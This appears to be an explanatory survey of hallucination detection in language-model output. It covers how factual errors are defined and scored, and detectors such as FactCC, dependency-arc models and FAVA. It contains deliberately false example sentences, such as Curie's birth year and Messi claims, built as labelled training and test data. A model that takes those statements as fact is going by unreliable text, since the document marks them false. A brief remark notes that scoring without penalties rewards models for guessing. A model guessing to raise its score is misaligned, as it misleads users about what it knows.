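# Detecting factual errors and hallucinated spans in generated text

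## What counts as a factual error and how detectors are scored

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece based on what came before. The text usually reads smoothly whether or not it is true. Researchers use the word *hallucination* both for false statements and for statements that the model's source documents don't support. Hallucination detection looks for such statements after the text has been written. Some detectors label an answer as a whole, while others mark the specific words that are false or unsupported. Marking words is harder, but it lets an editor keep the sound part of an answer and fix the rest. The marks can also help train models that make fewer errors, as Huang and Lane (2026) note in *SHAM-Bench*, a benchmark (a standard test) that combines six collections of text in which people had marked the errors.

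Current figures on how often models go wrong need careful reading. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), put the "hallucination rate" of OpenAI's new models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol at 59% and 55%. This does not mean that 59% of what GPT-6.2 Astra writes is false. The number comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of 3,000 questions which models answer in their own words and without web search or other tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Correct answers drop out of the calculation altogether, as the definition in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* makes plain:

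hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

So the rate measures how often a model guesses wrong when it does not have the right answer. Suppose one model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 177 wrong, and declines or half-answers the other 123. Suppose a second answers 200 correctly, gets 472 wrong, and declines or half-answers 328. Both have a rate of 59%, though the first is wrong on 18% of all the questions and the second on 47%. A model with a high rate can still know a lot. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, answered a larger share of the questions correctly than any model except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, 4%, but LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of just 8%, presumably because it so often declines to answer. The questions are harder than most that people ask, because the firm has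 removed those that had become too easy. When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that grading with no penalty for wrong answers gives models, and the companies that train them, a reason to attempt every question.

Other figures are also called hallucination rates. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the same line, first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and a few hours later gave 2%, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI was almost certainly counting something other than wrong guesses on hard questions.

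### Factuality and faithfulness

The term hallucination covers failures of both factuality and faithfulness, and a text can fail at one but not the other. *Factuality* is agreement with what is true in the world, while *faithfulness* is agreement with a given source document, whether or not that document is true. Suppose an encyclopedia article misprints Marie Curie's birth year as 1869 instead of 1867. A summary that repeats 1869 is faithful but factually wrong, and one that silently corrects the year to 1867 is factually right but unfaithful.

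In *Mycelium*, a study of how hallucination benchmarks differ, Belikova and Rykov (2026) distinguish faithfulness from factuality by the evidence used to judge a statement. That evidence may support the statement, contradict it or leave it undetermined. For faithfulness, the evidence is a document supplied with the request or passages retrieved by a search. For factuality, it is knowledge of the world as of some date, because a correct answer to a question such as who heads a government can become outdated. Undetermined statements have not been shown to be false, so benchmark makers must decide whether to count them as errors.

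### An example sentence and the units of judgement

The following sentence has three faults of different kinds:

> Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1869, won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903 with her husband, and read poetry at breakfast.

The date of birth is wrong. The claim about the prize mixes up two real Nobel Prizes. Curie won the physics prize with her husband in 1903 and the chemistry prize in 1911. We assume that no surviving record confirms or refutes the claim about poetry.

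A detector can judge text at several sizes. The largest is the *response*, everything a model wrote in answer to one request. One verdict per response is enough for filtering out bad answers but doesn't help repair them. A *sentence* is smaller, but marking the whole Curie sentence false rejects the correct birthplace, Warsaw, along with the wrong birth year, 1869. A *claim* is a single statement that can be checked by itself. The Curie sentence can naturally be split into five claims: she was born in Warsaw, she was born in 1869, she won the chemistry prize in 1903, she won a Nobel Prize with her husband, and she read poetry at breakfast. Someone else might combine the two claims about prizes and count four, which would change every percentage computed over the claims. Belikova and Rykov therefore treat splitting text into claims as part of the detection method rather than as neutral preparation.

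An *entity* is a named person, place, organisation, date, number or citation. The Curie sentence also has five of these: Marie Curie, Warsaw, 1869, the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and 1903. A *span* is any continuous stretch of words or characters, such as "read poetry at breakfast", and people who mark spans by hand often disagree about where one begins and ends. A *token* is the word or piece of a word that a language model reads and writes as one unit. Labels on small units are easy to convert into labels on larger ones, because any sentence with a token marked as wrong contains an error. The reverse takes further work, since a label on a sentence doesn't show which of its tokens are wrong.

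### Precision, recall and F1

To score a detector, an evaluator compares its flags with *labels*, the recorded verdicts that the evaluator takes as correct. Treat each of the 23 words in the Curie sentence as one token. Six of them are labeled "at fault": "1869", "Chemistry", and the four words "read poetry at breakfast". If a detector flags five words, "1869" and "in Chemistry in 1903", then two of its flags are right (true positives, TP = 2), three are wrong (false positives, FP = 3), and it misses four at-fault words (false negatives, FN = 4).

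- *Precision*, the share of flags that are right: TP / (TP + FP) = 2/5 = 0.40
- *Recall*, the share of errors that the detector finds: TP / (TP + FN) = 2/6 = 0.33
- *F1*, the harmonic mean of the two: 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 4/11 = 0.36

If the labels covered only what is demonstrably false, the four words about poetry at the end would no longer count as misses, and the same five flags would give a recall of 1 and an F1 of 4/7, or 0.57.

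The size of the unit being scored matters as much. The table shows scores for the same flags at four unit sizes. The labels again include all three faults, and an item counts as flagged if a flag overlaps any of the words that express it.

| Unit | Items | At fault | Flagged | Rightly flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 23 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
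| Entity | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Claim | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Sentence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The entity and claim rows have the same F1 for opposite reasons. The remark about poetry contains no entity, so the detector cannot miss it at the entity level, but the needless flag on 1903 counts against it. At the claim level, that flag doesn't lower the score, but the poetry remark counts as a miss. In a similar demonstration by Belikova and Rykov, one prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00 depending on whether the annotations and the matching metric work by character, word, entity or sentence. Huang and Lane deal with the problem by converting everything to common units. They label each token or sentence 1 if it overlaps any span that a person marked, and 0 otherwise.

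The share of words on which detector and labels agree is a poor score because most words are usually correct. In the summaries that SHAM-Bench takes from RAGTruth, a collection of responses by recent language models, people marked only 3% of the words as errors, so a detector that never flagged anything would agree with the labels 97% of the time. F1 doesn't count correct words that the detector leaves unflagged, which is partly why Huang and Lane chose it. Some researchers instead report intersection over union (IoU), TP / (TP + FP + FN), which is 2/9 for the imagined detector. For any one pair of flags and labels, either score can be calculated from the other, since F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

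F1 also has a weakness, which is that a detector can raise its score by flagging too many words when errors are dense. A detector that flagged all 23 words of the Curie sentence would score 12/29, or 0.41, higher than the more discriminating detector above. Something similar happens in practice on another set of summaries in SHAM-Bench, most of them written by systems that predate today's language models, where 47% of the words are marked as errors. PsiloQA, a detector whose training examples nearly all contained errors, reached an F1 of 0.55 on this set but only 0.05 on the RAGTruth summaries.

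Text with no errors needs a special rule, because recall is 0 divided by 0. The results in SHAM-Bench suggest that it uses the common convention, which gives a detector 1 if it flags nothing and 0 if it flags anything. On responses without marked errors, the small open model Qwen3-4B averaged 0.13 when Huang and Lane had it mark errors straight away, and 0.67 when they let it reason first. Under that convention, these averages are roughly the share of those responses in which the model flagged nothing.

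### Scores that do not depend on one threshold

Many detectors give each item a number, higher for more suspicious items, and leave the user to choose the threshold above which to flag. *AUC*, short for "area under the curve", measures such a detector without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random false item above a random true one, with ties counting half:

AUC = P(s(f) > s(c)) + ½ P(s(f) = s(c))

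Here, s is the detector's score, f is a random faulty item and c is a random correct item. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a detector gives the three faulty Curie claims scores of 0.9 (birth in 1869), 0.7 (poetry) and 0.4 (the chemistry prize in 1903), and the two correct claims 0.5 (winning a prize with her husband) and 0.2 (Warsaw). Pairing each faulty claim with each correct one makes six pairs. The faulty claim scores higher in all of them except one, where the chemistry prize scores below the prize with her husband, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

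AUC covers every threshold, including many that nobody would use. For a newspaper that can tolerate only a few false alarms, a more useful measure is the *recall at a fixed false-positive rate*. The false-positive rate is the share of correct items that are wrongly flagged. The evaluator picks a limit α, say 10%, and finds the lowest threshold θ for which P(s(c) ≥ θ) ≤ α. The recall at that limit is P(s(f) ≥ θ), the share of faulty items that score at least θ. If α is zero in the Curie example, the threshold must be above 0.5, and the detector catches two of the three faulty claims. When errors are rare, even a low false-positive rate can mean that most flagged items are correct.

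Both measures require scores to rank, but several detectors in SHAM-Bench return only marked spans. This is another reason Huang and Lane chose F1.

### What detectors examine, and where labels come from

Many detectors that work from text alone rely on *entailment*, the relation in which one text, if true, makes another text true. "Marie and Pierre Curie shared the 1903 physics prize" entails "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize" but not "Marie Curie enjoyed poetry". A model trained to recognise entailment can check whether a source entails a claim, or whether one answer entails another.

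Other detectors need access to a model's internals. A model processes text through successive stages of calculation, called layers, before choosing the next token. A *hidden state* is the list of numbers it computes for a token at one layer. These numbers depend on context, so "1869" has a different hidden state in a biography of Curie than in a history of the Suez Canal.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as falsehood, from a model's hidden states. Researchers run labelled text through the model, record its hidden states, and fit the probe to predict the labels. If the model that wrote the text is closed, some probes can use the hidden states of a second, open model that reads the same text. Belikova and Rykov ask researchers to report when they do this, because the signal then comes from a model that didn't write the text.

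Labels come from three main sources. The first is deliberate insertion, where someone introduces an error into a correct sentence, such as changing 1867 to 1869, and records which word changed. The second is human judgement, where people read a text and mark what they think is false or unsupported. The third is search, where a person or program looks for evidence on the web or in a reference work and records the outcome. For HalluEntity, a set of biographies written by the older model GPT-3.5, Huang and Lane describe a pipeline that checks claims against Wikipedia and then maps the verdicts back to the entities in the text.

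Errors also differ in how they got into the text. A *synthetic error* is one that a person, or a language model following instructions, put into correct text on purpose. A *natural error* is one that a model made while doing an ordinary task. An *elicited error* falls between the two, because a model made it itself but under conditions arranged to provoke errors. The training data for the PsiloQA detector contain elicited errors. Various models answered questions based on Wikipedia without seeing the passages that held the answers, and GPT-4o then marked the false spans by comparing each response with a reference answer and retrieved text. Usage varies, since Belikova and Rykov call the PsiloQA data "semi-natural" and Huang and Lane call them synthetic.

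## Errors made by rule (FactCC)

The easiest way to get labelled errors is to have a program insert them into correct text by fixed rules. The best-known detector trained this way is FactCC, which Kryściński, McCann and colleagues built to check whether a summary of a news article is faithful to it (*Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, 2019).

Earlier studies had found factual errors in up to 30% of the summaries that neural networks wrote, but no collection of human-labelled summaries was large enough to train a detector. When the FactCC team paid online workers to label summaries, the workers disagreed too often for the labels to be reliable. Tobias Falke and colleagues had run into the same problem, needing 12 judgements per example to reach an agreement score of 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

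### How the rules work

The team first read the output of existing summarisers and found that most errors involved wrong names, numbers or pronouns. Errors of negation and common sense were rarer. The rules imitate all of these except common-sense errors, which are hard to write rules for. The procedure has four steps.

1. Pick a sentence at random from a news article. It comes from the article, so label it correct.
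2. Paraphrase it by machine-translating it into another language (French, German, Chinese, Spanish or Russian) and back into English. Label the result correct too.
3. Make false versions of these correct sentences. One rule swaps a name for another name in the same article, and another does the same for numbers and dates. A third swaps a pronoun for another of the same grammatical type, and a fourth adds or removes "not" after an auxiliary verb such as "was" or "had". Label the results incorrect.
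4. Add noise by duplicating or deleting tokens at random. The labels stay as they were.

Suppose an article about Marie Curie also mentions Warsaw and the year 1903, and the program picks the sentence in the first row of this table.

| Step | Sentence | Label | Recorded error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | By 1911, Curie had won a second Nobel Prize for her work in Paris. | Correct | None |
| Paraphrase | Curie's work in Paris had earned her a second Nobel Prize by 1911. | Correct | None |
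| Name swap | By 1911, Curie had won a second Nobel Prize for her work in Warsaw. | Incorrect | "Warsaw" |
| Number swap | By 1903, Curie had won a second Nobel Prize for her work in Paris. | Incorrect | "1903" |
| Pronoun swap | By 1911, Curie had won a second Nobel Prize for his work in Paris. | Incorrect | "his" |
| Negation | By 1911, Curie had not won a second Nobel Prize for her work in Paris. | Incorrect | "not" |
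| Noise, added to the name swap | By 1911, Curie had won a second second Nobel Prize for her work in Warsaw. | Incorrect | "Warsaw" |

The noise is there because summarisers sometimes repeat or drop words, and a detector shouldn't treat every clumsy sentence as a false one.

Much of the method's appeal comes from the information in the last column. Because the program inserts each error itself, it already has the error's position, and no one has to search for it. FactCC's program also stores the location of the source sentence in the article. Each example can therefore come with both the incorrect words and the passage that shows what they should have been, without extra work.

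The replacement names and numbers come from the same article, so a detector can't catch them just by looking for words that the article lacks. But this also means the rules never introduce a name or number from outside the article, which turned out to matter a great deal. The swaps can also be crude. The rules draw people, places and institutions from a single pool, so in one published example the football coach Guy Luzon becomes "Charlton coach Bordeaux". In another, "his estranged wife" becomes "your estranged wife". A reader could reject either sentence without reading the article, and a detector might learn to do the same.

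The team ran the procedure on articles from CNN/Daily Mail, a standard collection of news stories with summaries. This produced 1,003,355 examples, of which 50.2% were incorrect.

### The detector and its span heads

FactCC is built on BERT, a Google language model designed to analyse text rather than write it. It uses the version with 110 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is very small by present standards. BERT receives the whole article together with one summary sentence, and a small classifier on top labels the sentence "consistent" or "inconsistent". Comparing the summary sentence with one article sentence at a time would not be enough, because summaries often merge several sentences, and a pronoun in one may refer to a name in another.

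A second version, FactCCX, adds output layers called *span heads*, which pick the tokens where a span starts and ends. One span covers the passage in the article that should support the summary sentence, and the other covers the words in the summary sentence that seem wrong. The training labels are the positions that the program recorded. FactCCX can't mark two separate errors in the same sentence because it picks only one start and one end for the error span.

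Kryściński and colleagues tested whether the highlights were useful by giving 100 summary sentences to paid workers, with three judging each sentence. In 81% of the responses, workers called the highlights in the summary sentence at least somewhat helpful. Other workers marked the sentences without seeing FactCCX's highlights. Their marks fully contained FactCCX's span 66% of the time, and the token-level F1 between the two was 0.67. Highlights also cut the average time per judgement from 225 to 178 seconds. Agreement between workers rose from 0.16 to 0.25, which is still low, and some of the rise may have come from workers seeing the same highlights.

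### Success on one kind of summary

The main test used natural errors. The team took 503 sentences from summaries that about ten existing systems had written of CNN/Daily Mail articles, and labelled each sentence themselves. Most of the sentences were correct, so the team reported *class-balanced accuracy*, which gives correct and incorrect sentences equal weight however many there are of each:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of incorrect sentences flagged + share of correct sentences passed)

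FactCC scored 74.15% and FactCCX 72.88%, while a detector that always gives the same verdict scores 50%. BERT models trained on two large human-labelled datasets did barely better than guessing. The model trained on MNLI, which contains pairs of sentences labelled for entailment, scored 51.51%. The one trained on FEVER, which contains claims to check against Wikipedia, scored 52.07%.

This looked like a clear success. Training on a million examples that a program had made from news articles worked better than training on datasets that had taken a great deal of human work, and the test used errors that summarisers had made. Anyone with a collection of articles could repeat the method in another field, and it marked words as well as sentences. Kryściński and colleagues suggested that training on the right type of text mattered more than having human labels, and that summarisers make errors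 that people writing false sentences do not.

Even then, there were reasons to be cautious about FactCC's lead. Before training the two comparison models, the team had removed all "neutral" examples, where the evidence neither supports nor contradicts the claim. Summaries that add unsupported details fall into this category, so the removal may have put the comparison models at a disadvantage. The gap was also much smaller on a second test, from Falke and colleagues, in which a detector had to score a correct summary sentence above an incorrect one. FactCC got 30.0% of the pairs wrong. The MNLI model got 32.1% wrong, according to the later conference version of the paper. Ranking two sentences requires no threshold, so the MNLI model's poor accuracy in the main test may have come largely from a poorly placed threshold between consistent and inconsistent.

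FactCC's own mistakes suggest a different weakness, which is that its rules don't cover some kinds of errors and paraphrases. In one article, North Korea accused Mexico of illegally holding one of its cargo ships. The summary said Mexico was accused of *using* the ship, and FactCC accepted it. In another, a lawyer called the allegations against a doctor "completely unsubstantiated". The summary called the charges baseless, and FactCC rejected it. The first summary changes what happened but keeps every name, and only the negation rule creates errors like that. The second is a loose paraphrase, which translating a sentence into another language and back rarely produces.

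### Failure on another

The conference version added a test on a different kind of summary, and there Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2020) found that the advantage disappeared. FactCC scored 54.11%, below the 59.92% of the model trained on MNLI. (On CNN/Daily Mail its score was now 72.65%, probably because the team had meanwhile fixed some mismatched test examples, as the project page explains.)

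The new summaries came from systems trained on XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles. Each article's summary is the one-sentence introduction a journalist wrote for it. Summaries in CNN/Daily Mail tend to reuse the article's sentences, but a news introduction has to restate the whole story in new words, and it often includes facts that the rest of the story never repeats.

The labels for these summaries came from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020). Three trained annotators read the journalist's summary and four systems' summaries for each of 500 XSum articles, and marked every span that the article did not support. They sorted the spans into two types. An *intrinsic* hallucination misuses material from the article, such as calling a candidate for mayor a former mayor. An *extrinsic* hallucination adds something that the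 article does not contain. For example, one article was about the London politician Zac Goldsmith and mentioned nobody named Nigel, but a system's summary referred to "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith".

Depending on the system, 63% to 72% of summaries contained at least one word that all three annotators marked as extrinsic, compared with 17% to 20% for intrinsic errors. Extrinsic words also appeared in 73% of the journalists' own summaries. Systems that learn to imitate such summaries also learn to add information, but they lack the journalist's knowledge. When annotators looked for evidence on the web, they found that over 90% of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations were wrong.

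In one XSum article, police said that a motorcyclist had died in a collision with a tractor, and gave no further details about the victim. The summary said the motorcyclist "has been named", and FactCC judged it consistent with the article. FactCC's rules never produce this kind of error. Kryściński and colleagues blamed the abstract style of the summaries. They pointed out that MNLI and FEVER contain claims that people wrote in their own words, while the FactCC program never paraphrased more than one sentence at a time. This explanation is plausible, but it leaves open whether the style of the summaries or the type of error contributed more to FactCC's mistakes.

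### Comparing made errors with real ones

In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) sorted errors by hand to see what the rules were missing. They kept the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic errors, and also grouped errors by which part of the sentence is wrong: a named entity or number, an event (who did what to whom), or another noun phrase, such as a description attached to the wrong thing. Bad grammar and stray words go into a separate class.

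Their running example is an article about the French football club Nîmes. Its former president, Jean-Marc Conrad, had tried to fix four matches, and investigators looked into seven of the club's games after an arrest in November. The table illustrates the six main types with sentences that might appear in a summary of that article.

| Part at fault | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
|---|---|---|
| Entity or number | Conrad tried to fix seven matches | The arrest came in October |
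| Event | Seven games were arrested | Conrad bribed players |
| Noun phrase | The former club Nîmes | The wealthy club Nîmes |

Goyal and Durrett classified the errors in 100 XSum summaries and 50 CNN/Daily Mail summaries, all by strong summarisers of the time, and in 50 sentences corrupted by rule. On CNN/Daily Mail, 93% of the errors were intrinsic, while on XSum about 62% were extrinsic. The rule-made errors were 66% intrinsic and 17% extrinsic, so they resembled the CNN/Daily Mail errors much more than the XSum ones. But even the intrinsic errors matched poorly. The rules altered events mostly by swapping pronouns, whereas a summariser might write that games were arrested. The rules also produced no intrinsic noun-phrase errors in the sample, though these made up at least a fifth of the errors in CNN/Daily Mail summaries.

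Goyal and Durrett also examined using a paraphrasing model to create errors. The model produces a list of candidate paraphrases for a sentence, ranked by probability. Those at the bottom of the list are more likely to have changed the meaning, so they can stand in for false sentences. Their errors are more varied than those produced by a few fixed rules, because nobody chooses them in advance.

They then trained detectors on 50,000 examples of each kind and tested them on real summaries that people had labelled. On CNN/Daily Mail, the detectors trained on rule-made errors came close to FactCC's original result. On XSum, detectors trained on either kind of error were not much better than guessing. The table shows the class-balanced accuracy of detectors that judge a whole sentence at once.

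| Training errors | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Made by rule | 72.3% | 50.9% |
| Low-ranked paraphrases | 64.4% | 54.2% |

The scores broadly follow the mix of errors. Training on swapped names and numbers carried over reasonably well where real summaries mostly garbled the article, but was nearly useless where they mostly invented things. Low-ranked paraphrases gave a slightly better result on XSum but scored eight points lower on CNN/Daily Mail, so variety alone wasn't enough.

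### Judging one grammatical link at a time

In the paper, Goyal and Durrett also examined whether a detector learns more from labels on parts of a sentence than from one label on the whole sentence. They used a model they had introduced the year before.

The model checks *dependency arcs*, which are links between pairs of words in a sentence, each labelled with a grammatical relation. A standard tool called a parser produces them. In "Seven games involving Nîmes were arrested last November", one arc joins "seven" to "games" as its number, another joins "Nîmes" to "games", and a third joins "games" to "arrested" as the thing arrested. For each arc, the model predicts whether the article supports the relation between the two words. The article mentions seven games involving Nîmes and an arrest in November, but it doesn't support the arc between "games" and "arrested".

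Arcs suit this kind of error well because the error is in the connection between two words. Both words appear in the article and neither is wrong by itself, so a detector that judges each word separately has no natural way to represent the error. An editor can also see from a failed arc which two words to check.

Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, describe the calculation. A pre-trained model similar to BERT, called ELECTRA, reads the source x together with the generated sentence h and produces a hidden state for every token. For an arc a, the detector joins three lists of numbers end to end:

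r(a) = [hidden state of the head word; hidden state of the dependent word; code for the relation]

In the arc between "games" and "arrested", the head is "arrested" and the dependent word is "games". A single layer of weights W then turns this list into a probability that the source supports the arc:

P(supported | a, x) = softmax(W r(a))

Softmax converts raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A sentence's score is the average of its arc scores. By definition, one unsupported arc should make a sentence false, but taking the lowest arc score proved unstable in practice. With averaging, however, one bad arc counts for less in a long sentence.

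In this earlier work, the labels for arcs came from low-ranked paraphrases. The program started with a sentence and a reference paraphrase that it took to be accurate, then had a model write ten more paraphrases. It labelled the arcs in the three lowest-ranked ones by a simple scheme:

- If the arc also occurs in the original sentence or the reference paraphrase, it is supported.
- If it occurs in neither of these but does occur in the top-ranked paraphrase, it gets no label, because it might be a harmless rewording.
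- Otherwise, it is unsupported.

Goyal and Durrett labelled the arcs in 100 sentence pairs by hand and agreed with the program 82% of the time. In some of the disagreements, the program had wrongly labelled synonyms as errors.

They also tried training the arc model on errors made by rule, in this case by swapping words of the same part of speech, such as two nouns. It classified 98.5% of arcs correctly on new word swaps, but only 71.6% on low-ranked paraphrases. In sentences where the only change was a harmless synonym, every arc counted as supported, but the model classified only 29.6% of them correctly and wrongly flagged the rest. It had apparently learned to treat changed words as errors, which may also be why FactCC rejected the paraphrase about the doctor's charges. Training on low-ranked paraphrases instead lowered accuracy on word swaps to 90.2% but raised it on synonyms to 82.9%.

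The arc model preferred the correct sentence in 83.6% of Falke and colleagues' sentence pairs, compared with 83.9% for people. FactCC's error rate on these pairs was 30.0%, so it chose correctly in 70.0% of them. Counting how many of a summary's arcs also occur in the source sentence, which requires no training, gave 74.8%. ELECTRA trained on MNLI for ordinary entailment reached 82.0%, so most of the arc model's lead over FactCC may come from its stronger base model.

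A method that checks the arcs in a summary can't detect what the summary leaves out. If the source is "In the morning, he goes jogging" and the output is just "In the morning", the source supports every arc and the score is high. The arcs also don't mark "not" or words like "all" and "some", so the detector has to infer these from the hidden states.

### What marked spans add to training

For XSum, Goyal and Durrett could use annotations published by Maynez and colleagues instead of made-up errors. They trained on 2,000 of these examples, compared with 50,000 for each kind of made-up error. A model trained only on whether each summary contained an error reached 65.6% on XSum. The arc model, which used the marked spans to decide which arcs were unsupported, reached 78.7%.

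The improvement from about 54% to 65.6% suggests that a detector can learn more from a small number of real errors than from a large number of artificial ones, at least when the artificial ones are of the wrong type. The further gain of 13 points suggests that it also matters where the labels are placed. If a 20-word summary has a single label, "false", a detector has to infer which words are wrong, and with 2,000 examples it can easily learn a coincidental pattern instead. Span labels separate the faulty part from the correct part and provide many more examples to learn from. In the earlier paraphrase data, 100,000 sentence pairs yielded 520,000 labelled arcs.

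The arc model differs from the sentence-level one in its design as well as its labels, so the spans may not account for all of the 13 points. But the arc model also did better in the 2020 experiments, where Goyal and Durrett trained both types of model on the same paraphrase data. It ranked 83.6% of the summary pairs correctly, against 73.9% for the sentence-level model. On pairs of paraphrases the gap was wider, at 79.0% against 58.0%.

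The benefit appeared even though the spans were imprecise. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) points out that Maynez and colleagues' annotators often marked an entire summary as one hallucinated span when it failed to capture the article's meaning. Such labels are hardly more specific than a label on the sentence.

Marked arcs can also help improve summarisers. The journalists' summaries in XSum contain many details that the articles don't support, and a system trained on them learns to produce such details. Goyal and Durrett used the arc model to find the unsupported words in these training summaries, then trained a summariser to imitate only the remaining words. Its average factuality score rose from 0.37 to 0.46.

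However, training on human labels did not make the detector generalise across datasets. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) combined nine collections of human-labelled summaries and grouped the summaries by the age of the system that produced them. On summaries from the newest systems, the arc model trained on human labels scored 73.1% for XSum but only 59.4% for CNN/Daily Mail, even with a threshold chosen separately for each collection.

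The model was trained on XSum summaries, which are full of invented details, while CNN/Daily Mail summaries contain few. It scored 69.7% on CNN/Daily Mail summaries by the oldest systems, and Goyal and Durrett's detector trained on rule-made errors had scored 72.3% on summaries of about the same age. In these experiments, a detector did best when its training errors resembled the errors in the text it had to check, so the results don't show that human labels are always better than rules.

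Tang and colleagues also found that detectors did worse on newer summarisers on CNN/Daily Mail, losing about 10 points on average between the oldest systems and the newest. One detector, which generates questions about a summary and checks the answers against the article, fell from 80.3% to 61.6%. The oldest systems made obvious mistakes, such as repeating themselves, and they produced 70% of the CNN/Daily Mail summaries in the test data, so an overall average mostly reflected the easy cases. FactCC's 503 test sentences came from systems of that older generation. Even the "newest" systems date from 2019 and 2020 and are far weaker than today's language models. The scores in all these experiments therefore measure how well detectors handled the errors of older summarisers, and can't be assumed to hold for current ones without a new test. Huang and Lane and others have since assembled text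 by more recent models for that purpose.

### Where rules are still in use

Rules remain attractive where nobody has labelled any errors, as in translation from Sinhala, a language of Sri Lanka, into English. In *Fact over Fiction*, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) started with correct English translations and swapped names, altered numbers, replaced words with their opposites, and exchanged subjects and objects. For some examples, they also had a translation model rewrite the English sentence with unusually random word choices. They then compared each altered sentence with the original and labelled every replaced or added word as an error, unless it was spelled almost the same as a nearby original word. This method therefore mislabels harmless synonyms in the randomly rewritten sentences, such as "stated" for "said", and doesn't label omissions.

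Their detector reached a token-level F1 of 0.84, but the test errors were made in the same way as its training data. The arc model trained on word swaps also looked better than it was on this kind of test. They did rule out the concern, which also applies to FactCC, that a detector might spot corrupted sentences by their oddness and ignore the source. Given the right Sinhala sentence, the detector told altered translations from correct ones with an AUC of 0.97. When they removed the Sinhala sentence or substituted a different one, the AUC dropped to chance.

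Rule-based training can be too narrow, as *FormalRx* (2026) shows for programs that translate mathematical statements into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A translation can be valid Lean but differ in meaning from the original. A detector trained on rule-made errors, such as changed constants and exponents, had a precision of 0.968 and a recall of 0.053. Nearly everything it flagged was a mistranslation, but it missed about 95% of mistranslations. Training on errors designed to cover a much broader range raised the F1 from 0.10 to 0.88.

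## Errors written by a language model (FAVA)

Fixed rules produce only the errors that someone thought to write a rule for. A language model can write many other kinds, such as an invented book title or a false detail about someone's private life. *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation* (2020) describes an early attempt in which a model called BART rewrote correct sentences with unsupported words in them, and a program found those words by comparing the two versions. BART couldn't follow instructions, but later models can, so a researcher can ask them for a particular type of error.

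In *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) used such requests to train FAVA, a detector that marks faulty words, identifies the type of error and, where possible, suggests a correction.

### Six types of error

The team developed its list of error types through pilot studies with specialists in natural language processing. Most of the list's examples are about the footballer Lionel Messi.

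| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | One name, date or number is wrong, and changing it makes the sentence true | Messi was born on 12 June 1987 (it was 24 June) |
| Relation | A verb, preposition or adjective gives the wrong relationship | Messi acquired the club PSG (PSG acquired Messi) |
| Contradictory sentence | The evidence contradicts the whole statement, and no small edit can fix it | Messi was never captain of Argentina |
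| Invented | The statement is about something that doesn't exist | Messi is known for his "airplane kick" |
| Subjective | The statement is an opinion | Messi is the best footballer in the world |
| Unverifiable | The statement is factual, but nothing on the web supports or contradicts it | Messi likes singing to his family |

FAVA learns to flag false statements, unverifiable statements, which may well be true, and subjective statements, which aren't factual claims. It suggests replacement words only for entity and relation errors, and marks the other four types for removal.

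### Making the training data

The procedure has four steps.

1. Take a passage from Wikipedia and have ChatGPT rewrite it in another genre, such as a blog post, a speech or a text message, using only the information in the passage.
2. Have a model insert errors one type at a time, keeping those already there. The model tags each change with its type, the words it removed and the words it added.
3. Strip out the tags and the removed words. This leaves an ordinary-looking passage with errors in it, which becomes the detector's input. The target output is the same passage with every error tagged and, where possible, corrected.
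4. Add the original Wikipedia passage and four other retrieved paragraphs as evidence, in random order.

Suppose the rewritten passage reads "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867." The language model first changes 1867 to 1869 and tags this as an entity error. It then adds "She read poetry at breakfast" and tags the sentence as unverifiable. FAVA receives both sentences without tags, together with the evidence. It must reproduce them with 1869 marked for deletion, 1867 in its place, and the sentence about poetry marked for removal.

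Mishra and colleagues inserted one type of error at a time because ChatGPT tended to confuse the types when asked for several at once. ChatGPT was also poor at writing plausible errors of the subtler types, so they used GPT-4 for the invented and unverifiable statements and ChatGPT for the rest.

The resulting training set had 35,074 examples, about 30,000 from Wikipedia passages and 5,000 from question-and-answer pairs. The Wikipedia examples contained 3.1 inserted errors on average, and the question-and-answer examples 1.4. Generating the data cost about $3,000. The team then trained Llama2-Chat 7B, a small open model from Meta, to turn inputs into targets. In use, a search program finds five Wikipedia passages related to a text, and FAVA writes the text out again with tags.

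People scored 50 generated examples from 0 to 2 for validity (whether the errors fitted the type definitions) and for quality (whether they were realistic and differed from the examples in the prompt). A passage scored 2 if all its errors met the standard, 1 if at least half did, and 0 otherwise. The averages were 1.66 for validity and 1.36 for quality, compared with 1.1 and 0.9 for data made with a single prompt, so inserting errors one type at a time helped. But an average of 1.36 means that at most 68% of passages scored 2 for quality, so at least 32% contained an error that did not meet the quality standard.

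### The inserted mix and the natural mix

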